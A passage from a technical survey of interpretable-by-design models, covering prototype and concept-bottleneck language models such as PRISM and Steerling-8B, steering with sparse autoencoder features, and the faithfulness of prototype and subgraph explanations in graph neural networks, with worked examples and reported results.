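The standard model is almost useless without the prototypes, so most of its predictive ability depends on them. The residual still matters, because a loss increase of 0.636 multiplies perplexity by 1.9. Activating fewer prototypes gives shorter and more specific explanations but makes predictions depend more on the residual.

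The first row is a control without the two clustering losses, which pull each prototype toward its nearest token vector and each token vector toward its nearest prototype. Its prototypes lie far from any real text, yet the removal test gives almost the same result. The test therefore shows that the network uses these directions, but not whether they mean anything. In one story about a cake, the strongest prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

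PRISM has no projection step. Ley and colleagues treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster because they argue that it should stand for a distribution over possible next words, while a single training passage has only one observed next word. PRISM is less open than ProtoPFormer to the objection that an unprojected prototype may lie far from any example, since a cosine similarity of 0.987 corresponds to an angle of about nine degrees. A reader still can't tell which words in a retrieved passage produced the match, because the token vector summarises all the text before it.

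Adding prototypes to a model that was already trained worked less well. When Ley and colleagues fitted them to an ordinary TinyStories model, the loss stayed about the same, but closeness reached at most 0.473. The prototypes accounted for 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94% in the model trained with them from the start. Vision transformers such as DINOv2 gave good prototypes without retraining, so the final layer of a language model may be less suited to being interpreted this way.

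At larger sizes, PRISM loses some quality compared with plain models. In five comparisons with plain models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens, PRISM's perplexity was always higher. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks ranged from 2.4 points lower to 0.1 points higher. On one of the two training collections, the largest PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the 49.7% average accuracy that its plain counterpart reached after 10 billion.

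The prototypes also reduce the computation needed to estimate which training texts influenced an output. Because each training position activates only a few prototypes, Ley and colleagues can store those activations once and reuse them for every query. On the TinyStories model, this was 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC, a standard method that uses the whole network's gradients. The stored activations recovered roughly 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%. Neither figure measures how the model would have behaved if it had never seen those texts.

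### Labelling a trillion tokens with concepts

Concept bottlenecks also started with text classification. Text Bottleneck Models, an early version, use GPT-4 to label the concepts in each text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) does not need GPT-4 for this, so it can train on classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts. It also extends concept bottlenecks to text generation. Its concept lists are short and specific to one task, such as a list of news topics, but a general text generator needs concepts that cover nearly everything people write about.

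In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs, which also took part in PRISM, built a vocabulary of concepts. They had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then reduced its 14 million distinct tags to about 33,600 content concepts by clustering, filtering and merging them. They added about 130 labels for tone, demographic references and safety-related topics, bringing the total to 33,732. A smaller network then labelled the whole training set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

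Madsen and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the concepts. Nine annotators reviewed 100 concepts, seeing only the words most typical of the passages assigned to each. They judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and that the words did not in 17%. In a second round with 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words, from 1 to 5. Names written by the language model averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. These results support the library, but they don't test whether a network trained on the labels represents the concepts faithfully.

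### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual

That network is Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model: instead of writing strictly from left to right, it fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64. Before the output layer, a concept module writes the final vector $h$ as a sum of three parts:

$$h=\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_iK_i}_{\hat k\ \text{(named)}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_jU_j}_{\hat u\ \text{(unnamed)}}+\varepsilon .$$

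The scores $k_i$ and $u_j$ lie between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ and $U_j$ are learned directions. The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones. The unnamed concepts have no labels and are meant to represent what the named ones don't cover. Madsen and colleagues take this idea from image generators. After a later training stage, a token can use at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

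The labels apply to whole passages and do not mark the tokens that express a concept. The model therefore combines its scores for the masked tokens of a passage into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t\big(1-k_{c,t}\big).$$

Three tokens with scores of 0.2 each give a probability of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, and a single token with a score of 0.9 gives 0.9. The concept loss compares this probability with the label. A second loss trains the unnamed part to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the correct named concepts.

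A third loss keeps the two parts from encoding the same information. If the rows of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the named and unnamed vectors of $N$ tokens, each $d$ numbers long and with the average subtracted, it is

$$L_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(N-1)}\,\lVert\Psi^{\top}\Phi\rVert_F^2 .$$

The loss is zero when no component of one part is linearly correlated with any component of the other, but the parts can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. For example, if a named component takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and an unnamed component is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first completely determines the second.

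Concept leakage can occur here too, because the language-modelling loss can push a concept's score toward whatever helps to predict the next word. Madsen and colleagues counter it by replacing the model's own concept scores with the correct labels for part of the training. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its direction promotes. The rating reached about 3.7 when the correct labels were used half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when their share fell to zero. In Steerling-8B's training, the correct labels were dropped only in the later part, and the rating stayed at 3.8.

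### How much of the prediction has a name?

Because $\varepsilon$ makes up any difference, the output layer receives exactly the same vector $h$ as it would without the module. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it, and they measure the result with a score called concept contribution. If the named part, the unnamed part and the residual add $s_{\text{named}}$, $s_{\text{unnamed}}$ and $s_{\text{res}}$ to the logit of a token, the score is

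$$1-\frac{|s_{\text{res}}|}{|s_{\text{named}}|+|s_{\text{unnamed}}|+|s_{\text{res}}|}.$$

The contribution score averaged 0.876 after the second of three training stages and 0.893 after the last. However, the score adds named and unnamed concepts together, so 0.893 is compatible with a model that relies mostly on unnamed concepts. For example, if the named part contributes 1, the unnamed part 7 and the residual 1, the score is 8/9 = 0.889, the same as if the named part contributed 7 and the unnamed part 1.

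Another trial suggests that the model depends a good deal on its unnamed part. Madsen and colleagues compressed the matrix of unnamed directions to about a fifteenth of its size and left the named concepts alone. Contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, with the difference going into the residual, but benchmark results hardly changed. Removing the residual altogether raises contribution to 1 by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, then levelled off at 31% instead of 36%, even with 135,000 concepts, three quarters of them unnamed.

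The measure of independence between the parts improved from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second training stage, then worsened to 2.863 when Madsen and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions. They suggest that concepts are harder to predict in a dialogue, where a question and its answer may differ more than neighbouring passages of a web page.

It is hard to tell how much the concepts reduce quality at this size, because Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other groups' models, not with an otherwise identical model without concepts. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3% using 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA 8B, another diffusion language model. Limited training data in mathematics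 and code and an unsuitable masking schedule also hurt its performance.

Smaller models allow a fairer comparison. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion language models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation $C$, and fitted the best achievable loss as a power of $C$. The exponent was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them for ordinary models, and −0.053 and −0.072 for diffusion models. Taken literally, these fits imply that concepts make loss fall faster as computation grows. Another possible explanation, which Madsen and colleagues also give, is that the full concept library hurts the smallest models most, because it takes up 89% of the parameters at the smallest size but only 4% at eight billion. The results support their main claim that the penalty from adding concepts does not grow with scale in this range.

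### Steering with built-in concepts

A user should be able to change the generated text by strengthening the concept a direction is named for. Madsen and colleagues tested this with a procedure based on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. For 72 random concepts, a language model rated from 0 to 2 how clearly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. The two average ratings were combined using the harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

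| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after first training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Describing the concept in the prompt worked better overall than steering the same model, because the text stayed more fluent. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to steering, which closed most of the gap with the earlier prompting result.

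The method adds the concept's direction to the transformer's vectors at a chosen layer and every layer after it, so the change builds up before it reaches the concept module. The radiologist in the "bone spur" example instead overwrites a score in the bottleneck. Because steering is a different intervention, its success doesn't directly test the contributions that an explanation lists.

### Discovered concepts and their controls

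Most language models have no concepts or prototypes built in, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to search the trained models for features. To measure how interpretable a feature is, they usually have a second language model read passages that activate it, write a description, and then predict which new passages will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. A feature can score well without influencing what the original model writes.

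Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable autoencoders are also more useful for steering a model. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, each with about 16,000 features. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and added each feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. They chose the best of six steering strengths on five instructions and evaluated it on five others. As in AxBench, a judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

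More interpretable autoencoders were somewhat better for steering. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features per token. It was close to zero or negative for those with 520 or more, but neither negative value was statistically significant.

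The study compares whole dictionaries, so it cannot tell whether the most readable feature within a dictionary is a good one to steer with. Wang and colleagues cite a reply by Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that steering works well when one chooses features by their effect on the output. Their own selection rule takes the $k$ most likely next tokens, with probabilities $p_j$, and computes

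$$C_k=-\frac1k\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j$$

before and after strengthening a feature. Features that change $C_k$ the most are candidates for steering. Wang and colleagues interpret a lower value as greater confidence, which is often the wrong way round. If the top two probabilities go from 50% and 30% to 90% and 5%, the prediction becomes more certain, but $C_2$ rises from 0.95 to 1.55. The ranking survives this because it uses only the size of the change.

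The rule improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over Arad and colleagues' criterion. Part of the gain may come from the last step, in which Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features and kept the best one for each autoencoder. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero, so a description of when a feature is active is a poor guide to what strengthening it will do.

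A more basic doubt is that random dictionaries can also score well on tests of discovered concepts, so a score means little until the same test has been run on a random dictionary. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random versions of sparse autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests, predicting a property from a few features and editing the model's behaviour. They also point to older work in which simple classifiers recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from randomised word vectors. Random concept vectors had also been enough for accurate image bottlenecks.

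The features also don't capture everything the model uses. Ley and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the final vectors of their plain TinyStories model and replaced those vectors with its reconstructions. The loss rose by 0.470, which makes perplexity 60% higher. The same procedure raised the loss by only 0.262 in PRISM, which was trained with prototypes from the start. Training with prototypes made the network easier to decompose, even with a method that doesn't use them.

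## How can a prototype be a graph, and does the network use it?

Prototypes seem a better fit for molecules than for text, because chemists already explain what a compound does by its functional groups. These are small fragments such as the nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). A prototype network could therefore report that a molecule probably causes mutations because part of it resembles part of a known mutagen. Three designs published between 2021 and 2023 were meant to give such explanations. Later tests of these and related networks found cases where the displayed fragment had little to do with the network's answer.

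### Why a graph has no patches

ProtoPNet's projection step can check every patch in the training set because each photograph has only 49 patches and one pass through the network computes all their vectors.

A molecule has no such list of candidates, because a fragment can have any size and shape. The compounds in MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labelled as mutagenic or not, have 18 atoms on average, and a set of 18 atoms has 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, subsets. Allowing only connected fragments reduces the number, but it can still grow exponentially with the number of atoms. In a star-shaped graph with one centre and 17 arms, the centre forms a connected fragment with any choice of arms, giving 131,072 fragments. Each candidate also needs its own pass through the network, because cutting it out changes the messages that its atoms receive.

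### One vector for two different graphs

Even an exhaustive search would not always settle what a prototype represents, because different graphs can have the same vector. Compare a ring of six nodes with a pair of separate triangles, and give all twelve nodes the same starting vector $h^{(0)}$. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of message-passing network, updates a node $v$ with neighbours $u$ and $w$ in these graphs by

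$$h_v^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W\cdot\tfrac13\big(h_v^{(t)}+h_u^{(t)}+h_w^{(t)}\big)\Big)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W h^{(t)}\big).$$

The three vectors are equal, so their average is the same vector. If the nodes start at 1 and $W=2$, all of them reach 2 after one round and 4 after two. Adding up the six nodes gives 24 for both the ring and the triangles. A prototype with the value 24 fits both perfectly, and a user can't determine from the network which of the two it represents. Other message and update functions don't help, since each node still receives the same two messages. If the readout takes the maximum instead of the sum, a ring of any size gets the value 4.

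Real atoms differ in type, which removes much of the ambiguity, and designers can add features. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) gave each node in their synthetic graphs the number of triangles it belongs to, which would separate the two graphs above. But the problem also occurs in connected molecules. Decalin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl of two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbons with matching hydrogen counts and only single bonds, and an ordinary message-passing network gives them the same vector.

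### ProtGNN and the search for a subgraph

*ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) keeps most of ProtoPNet's prototype layer. A graph network turns the whole input graph into one vector $h$, and the prototype layer compares $h$ with five prototypes per class, using ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity. A linear layer then adds up the scores. Training uses the cluster and separation losses, plus a diversity loss that penalises two prototypes of the same class if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.3.

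For projection, Zhang and colleagues replaced the exhaustive comparison with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go:

1. Start from a training graph of the prototype's class.
2. Remove one node at a time from the outside, so that the remaining graph stays connected. The search considers up to ten different removals at each point.
3. Stop at about five nodes, compute the remaining subgraph's vector, and record its similarity to the prototype as a reward for every removal on the way.
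4. Repeat this 20 times, and then replace the prototype with the vector of the most similar subgraph found.

At each point, the search picks the removal $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+\lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average reward so far, $R$ is the similarity right after the removal, $C$ counts earlier visits, and $\lambda=5$. Suppose that one removal has had three visits, with $Q=2$ and $R=1.5$, and another has had none, with $Q=0$ and $R=1$. The values are 5.2 and 8.7, so the search tries the new one. With only 20 repetitions, it finds a good match but not necessarily the closest one.

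After projection, each prototype is the vector of a small fragment, but ProtGNN compares it with the vector of an entire molecule. An extended version, ProtGNN+, therefore selects a part of the input for each prototype. A small network computes a score between 0 and 1 for every edge,

$$e_{ij}=\sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([z_i;z_j;p_k])\big),$$

from the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ of the two nodes and the prototype $p_k$. It learns to choose subgraphs that resemble the prototype, with a penalty if the scores add up to more than ten edges. ProtGNN+ then encodes the chosen subgraph and uses its similarity for the prediction. On BBBP, a set of 2,039 compounds labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain, this raised the training time from 506 to 633 seconds. Using tree search for the same purpose took more than two hours.

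Zhang and colleagues tested ProtGNN with three types of graph network on five datasets of molecules, sentences and synthetic graphs. ProtGNN was more accurate than the plain network in 12 of the 15 combinations. Their evidence for the explanations consists of examples. On MUTAG, the prototypes for mutagenic compounds showed nitro groups and carbon rings, and in a positive sentence the sampler selected "never worry about bored". Zhang and colleagues conclude that such explanations are always faithful because they are part of the computation, but they did not test this by removing the highlighted parts.

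### PxGNN and prototypes drawn by a generator

Dai and Wang (2022), in *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, object that tree search is slow and that a fragment of a training graph may not be typical of its class. Their PxGNN generates its prototypes instead:

1. An encoder learns to classify the training graphs, while a generator learns to reconstruct them from the encoder's node vectors.
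2. K-means groups the graph vectors of each class, and the real graph nearest to each cluster centre becomes the starting point for a prototype.
3. Training adjusts the prototype's node vectors, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point.
4. The generator decodes these vectors into node features and a probability for every possible edge. It keeps an edge that exists in the starting graph if its probability exceeds 0.2, and adds a new edge only above 0.8.
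5. The encoder turns the finished prototype graph back into a vector and compares it with the input graph.

The most similar prototypes then vote on the class. If $s_i$ is the similarity to prototype $i$ and $y_i$ its class, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sum_i a_i y_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/\tau)},$$

with $\tau=1$ in the experiments. For instance, two mutagenic prototypes with similarities of −1 and −2 and a harmless one with −2 give a probability of 79% for "mutagenic".

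PxGNN encodes the decoded graph itself, so the graph a reader sees is close to the one the network compares with the input, though a drawing leaves out the edge weights. But the graph doesn't have to occur in the training data or even be a possible molecule, so it wouldn't satisfy those who require a prototype to come from a real example.

PxGNN was slightly more accurate than a plain GCN on all four real datasets, for example 82.0% against 80.8% on a network of scientific citations. To test the prototypes, Dai and Wang gave them to a separately trained network. On MUTAG, that network's average confidence in the right class was 94.5% for PxGNN's prototypes and 55.9% for ProtGNN's. This comparison favours PxGNN, because its prototypes resemble complete training graphs, while ProtGNN's are fragments of a kind absent from that network's training data. Dai and Wang also chose PxGNN's settings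 partly by the quality of its prototypes. The better evidence comes from synthetic graphs in which the correct prototype is a five-node "house". PxGNN's prototypes were at a distance of 0.105 from it, compared with 0.364 and 0.606 for those from two post-hoc methods.

### PGIB and the information bottleneck

Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, argue that ProtGNN's whole-graph vectors lead to the wrong prototypes. In their MUTAG example, ProtGNN's prototype for a mutagenic molecule contained many carbon rings but no nitro group. They consider the rings irrelevant to mutagenicity, but Zhang and colleagues count both rings and nitro groups as signs of it. So whether a prototype that shows a ring is a success depends on which view one accepts.

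Their network, PGIB, picks out the important part of the input before comparing it with the prototypes. It follows the information bottleneck principle, which looks for a subgraph $G_{\text{sub}}$ that solves

$$\min_{G_{\text{sub}}}\;-I(Y;G_{\text{sub}})+\beta\,I(G;G_{\text{sub}}).$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The subgraph should reveal as much as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the rest of the graph $G$. PGIB approximates this with noise. After message passing, it computes a probability $p_i$ for each node and replaces the node's vector $h_i$ with

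$$z_i=\lambda_i h_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. A node with $p_i=0.9$ thus keeps its vector nine times out of ten. PGIB pools the results into one vector and compares it with the prototypes, seven per class at the start. During training it repeatedly merges those that respond most alike, and it projects the prototypes onto training subgraphs by tree search, as ProtGNN does.

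PGIB was more accurate than ProtGNN on all four of the paper's classification datasets, by 3.7 to 5.0 points. To test the explanations, Seo and colleagues predicted properties of drug-like molecules from only the half of each molecule that PGIB rated most important. PGIB beat four other explanation methods, but accuracy still fell by 38 to 54 points. A subgraph that holds everything relevant to the label should have preserved most of the accuracy. Removing the important half instead lowered accuracy by 64 to 80 points, so the ranking does contain information.

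The accuracy gains are hard to interpret because results on the small MUTAG set vary widely between papers. The table shows the accuracy (%) of GIN, another common graph network, and of ProtGNN, as reported in the papers that introduced each design.

| New design | GIN alone | ProtGNN | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN+ | 93.3 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| PxGNN | 87.1 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| PGIB | 80.5 | 80.5 | 85.5 |

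GIN's accuracy varies by almost 13 points across rows, more than the methods differ within any row. The ProtGNN and PGIB experiments held out 10% of the compounds for testing, so each test molecule changes the accuracy of a single run by about five points.

### Comparison with random subgraphs

Christiansen and colleagues independently tested ProtGNN and two related designs, PIGNN and GISST. PIGNN compares prototypes with the vectors of single nodes instead of the whole graph. GISST has no prototypes and learns importance scores for edges and features, with a penalty that keeps the selection small.

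For each graph, they gave the trained network only the subgraph named in the explanation, and then only the rest of the graph. They recorded how often the network's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the explanation is good, the answer should rarely change when the network gets only the subgraph, and often change when it gets only the rest. They repeated both tests with random subgraphs of the same size. All figures in the table are percentages. Ba2Motif is a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on whether a graph contains a house or a five-node ring.

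| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Changed, explanation only | Changed, random part only | Changed, explanation removed | Changed, random part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN, BBBP | 85 | 14 | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| ProtGNN, MUTAG | 82 | 10 | 18 | 34 | 20 |
| PIGNN, BBBP | 86 | 7 | 20 | 33 | 22 |
| PIGNN, Ba2Motif | 100 | 59 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| GISST, BBBP | 87 | 29 | 21 | 16 | 20 |

ProtGNN's explanations were better than random ones on MUTAG, but on BBBP, removing them had about the same effect as removing a random part of the graph. PIGNN classified every Ba2Motif graph correctly, yet deleting its explanation subgraph almost never changed the classification. A variant with a different prototype layer did much better on that dataset, so the fact that PIGNN compares single nodes does not fully explain the failure. ProtGNN reached only 51% accuracy on Ba2Motif, and Christiansen and colleagues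 excluded its explanations for that dataset from their analysis.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype explanation is faithful to the similarity scores but is no longer guaranteed to be faithful once the network translates them into nodes and edges, because the translation is usually inexact. In the extreme case of the ring and the two triangles, one vector translates into two different graphs. Extracting prototypes from a trained network doesn't solve this problem. *DGPExplainer* (2026), which extracts them for graphs that change over time, cautions that such prototypes may be artefacts of the extraction method.

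The choice of test matters too. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that common tests of whether an explanation is necessary ignore irrelevant edges in it. These tests delete the whole explanation, which has the same effect whether it contains only the decisive edge or that edge and twenty others. They propose instead deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation, which is less likely to remove the decisive edge if there are many irrelevant ones. For GSAT, a network that learns a score for each edge, they compared explanations containing the top 30% and the top 90% of edges. An older score rose slightly for the larger explanation, from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

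### What message passing has already spread

PGIB hides unimportant nodes only after message passing, when the remaining nodes' vectors already contain information about them. Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbons with a nitro group attached. After three rounds of message passing, the nitrogen's vector depends on the atoms within three bonds of it, which include both oxygens and all but the farthest carbon. If PGIB then replaces all six carbons with noise, the explanation shows just the nitro group, but the prediction may still depend on the ring. Part-based vision transformers have the same weakness when they mask an image after attention has mixed information between its patches.

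PGIB's final layer receives the subgraph's vector as well as the similarity scores. The network can therefore classify a molecule without relying on its prototypes, and removing a prototype might not change the answer. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports low faithfulness for both PGIB and ProtGNN in tests of their explanations of whole classes.

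Masks that act before or during message passing can also leak if they only weaken edges. GSAT's training pushes unimportant edges toward a fixed value $r$ rather than zero. If $r=0.5$, an edge outside the displayed subgraph still passes half its message.

A stricter design cuts out the subgraph and restarts message passing from the original node features, so the node vectors inside the subgraph contain no information from outside it. ProtGNN+ comes close, because it encodes the selected subgraph again. But its sampler chooses the edges using node vectors from the whole molecule, so the choice can carry information about the parts left out.

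### A subgraph that works as a code

*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies self-explaining networks in which an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph alone. The subgraph therefore looks like a faithful explanation by construction.

Their example uses graphs with red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node in every graph. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means 1 and green means 0. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation for every graph is a single node that has no bearing on the label. Green and violet could swap roles without changing any prediction.

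Azzolin and colleagues prove that this kind of solution can be optimal for five published designs, including GSAT. Their proof assumes that every graph contains a suitable node for each class and that the extractor makes clear-cut choices. Training rewards accuracy and small subgraphs, and a single node is the smallest possible subgraph.

The theorem shows only that such solutions exist, so they also trained three designs in the usual way, with settings that favoured small explanations. GSAT and SMGNN penalise large subgraphs, and DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The table lists what the explanations typically highlighted, and its last column gives the share of them that the paper's new test rejected. The digits are handwritten numerals converted into graphs of image regions.

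| Network | Data | Accuracy (%) | Typical explanation | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | Coloured nodes | 98.9 | Green and violet nodes | 86.8 |
| DIR | Coloured nodes | 98.0 | Green and violet nodes | 70.2 |
| SMGNN | Digits | 86.8 | Background | 99.5 |
| GSAT | Digits | 94.7 | The digit | 2.4 |
| DIR | Sentences | 82.5 | Punctuation and common words | 49.5 |
| SMGNN | Sentences | 83.0 | Emotional words | 4.3 |
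| GSAT | Sentences | 84.0 | The whole sentence | 0.0 |

SMGNN thus gave sensible explanations for sentences and meaningless ones for digits, although its accuracy was similar on both. On MUTAG, GSAT and SMGNN highlighted single atoms that give little information about mutagenicity, rather than functional groups. DIR's results partly reflect an extreme setting, since Azzolin and colleagues let it keep only 1% of the nodes for the coloured graphs and 10% for the sentences, instead of the usual 50% and 60%. Someone who controls the training can also produce misleading explanations on purpose.

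None of these three networks uses prototypes. PGIB is the most similar to them because it also trains its mask together with the classifier, so the mask could learn a similar code. ProtGNN+ trains its sampler only to find the best match for each prototype, so the sampler is less likely to encode the label. Azzolin and colleagues did not test PGIB or ProtGNN+.

### Testing with larger subgraphs

The usual tests can miss these codes because each allows only one kind of change. If an evaluator deletes everything except the green node, the extractor finds no red or blue nodes and selects green again, so the prediction stays the same. Deleting edges has no effect either, because the label depends only on nodes.

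Azzolin and colleagues' Extension Sufficiency Test instead keeps the explanation $R$ and adds back any part of the original graph $G$. It looks for the largest change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big),$$

where $f$ is the whole network and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. Take a graph with three red nodes, two blue ones, and the green and violet nodes. The prediction is 0 and the explanation is the green node. If the evaluator keeps green, violet and the two blue nodes, blue now outnumbers red and the prediction becomes 1. The green node was therefore not enough to determine the answer.

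Checking every $G'$ would take too long, so the test uses 50 samples per graph. On networks that Azzolin and colleagues had trained to give meaningless explanations, it rejected 48% to 100% of these explanations, while several older tests rejected almost none on some datasets. With more samples, its lowest rejection rates rose to about 65%. The test may reject a faithful explanation, because a partial graph can change the prediction merely by looking unlike the training data. It also can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation, which is why GSAT passed perfectly by highlighting whole sentences.

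### Stable scores and simple rules

Message passing also makes the explanations unstable. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran four self-explaining networks on the explanatory subgraphs those networks had produced, and often got different edge scores. A network computes an edge's score from the vectors of its two nodes, which depend on the surrounding edges, so the score can change once the explanation weakens those edges. On Ba2Motif, the changes mostly affected edges outside the house or ring that determines the label.

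Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the scores that change. If an edge has score $m^{(1)}$ in the first run and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its new score is

$$\tilde m=\max\Big(0,\;\big(1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|\big)\,m^{(1)}\Big).$$

With $\eta=1$, an edge whose score changes from 0.95 to 0.30 gets an adjusted score of 0.33, while one whose score changes from 0.90 to 0.85 gets 0.86 and now ranks higher. The adjustment requires no retraining and adds about 4% to 6% to the computation. Tai and colleagues report better explanations across several networks and datasets. But a stable explanation can still be wrong, as in the coloured-node example, where the extractor selects the green node again when it receives only that node.

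They also found that penalizing explanation size too heavily does harm. As they strengthened SMGNN's size penalty on Ba2Motif, accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%, and even the scores of the truly important edges began to depend on their surroundings.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under idealised conditions, GSAT and similar networks learn to select the smallest subgraph that produces the right label by itself. This subgraph is a good enough explanation if the label depends on whether a motif is present, such as a nitro group, because adding more of the graph can't remove the motif. It can fail as an explanation when the label depends on a property of the whole graph. For example, suppose one classifier checks whether a graph has any edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. Both answer "yes" for a triangle, and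 the smallest explanation for either is a single edge, so you can't tell from it which rule the classifier follows. If the explanation must remain sufficient whichever other parts of the triangle are added back, it needs one edge for the first rule and two for the second. In general, such explanations take a lot of computation to find and can be very large.

Azzolin and colleagues therefore combine a self-explaining graph network with a simple, readable rule that uses node features but ignores the edges. Their Dual-Channel network learns whether to use the rule, the subgraph or both. In the coloured-node task, a rule that compares the numbers of red and blue nodes would be a complete explanation without a subgraph. On three synthetic and five real datasets, the combination was at least as accurate as common self-explaining networks and could recover short rules.

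## How are concepts found or built into graph neural networks?

Prototype networks for graphs are limited because each prototype has to be one particular graph, whereas a concept can be a pattern that many nodes in many graphs share. Such patterns are also easier to collect from graphs than from images. ACE, which discovers image concepts by clustering, has to cut pictures into segments and run each one through the network, but a graph network already computes a vector for every node that summarises the node's surroundings.

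### Clusters of nodes

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) adapts ACE to graphs by applying k-means to the node vectors from the last round of message passing and treating each of the $k$ clusters as a concept. It illustrates each concept by drawing the five nodes closest to the cluster's centre, each with all its neighbours up to $n$ steps away. The user chooses $k$ and $n$.

The main benchmark, BA-Shapes, is a single artificial graph of 700 nodes. It consists of a random background of 300 nodes, 80 attached houses of five nodes each, and 70 extra random edges. A house is a square with a triangle on top, so it has one roof node, two middle nodes and two bottom nodes. The graph neural network has to classify each node as roof, middle, bottom or background, and the clusters should match these roles.

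A small calculation shows which clusters to expect. Every node starts with the value 1, and in each round its value is replaced by the sum of its neighbours' values. The table compares a house on its own with one whose left middle node is also linked to a background node with ten neighbours.

| Node | Alone, round 1 | Alone, round 2 | Attached, round 1 | Attached, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
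| Left middle | 3 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Right middle | 3 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Left bottom | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Right bottom | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

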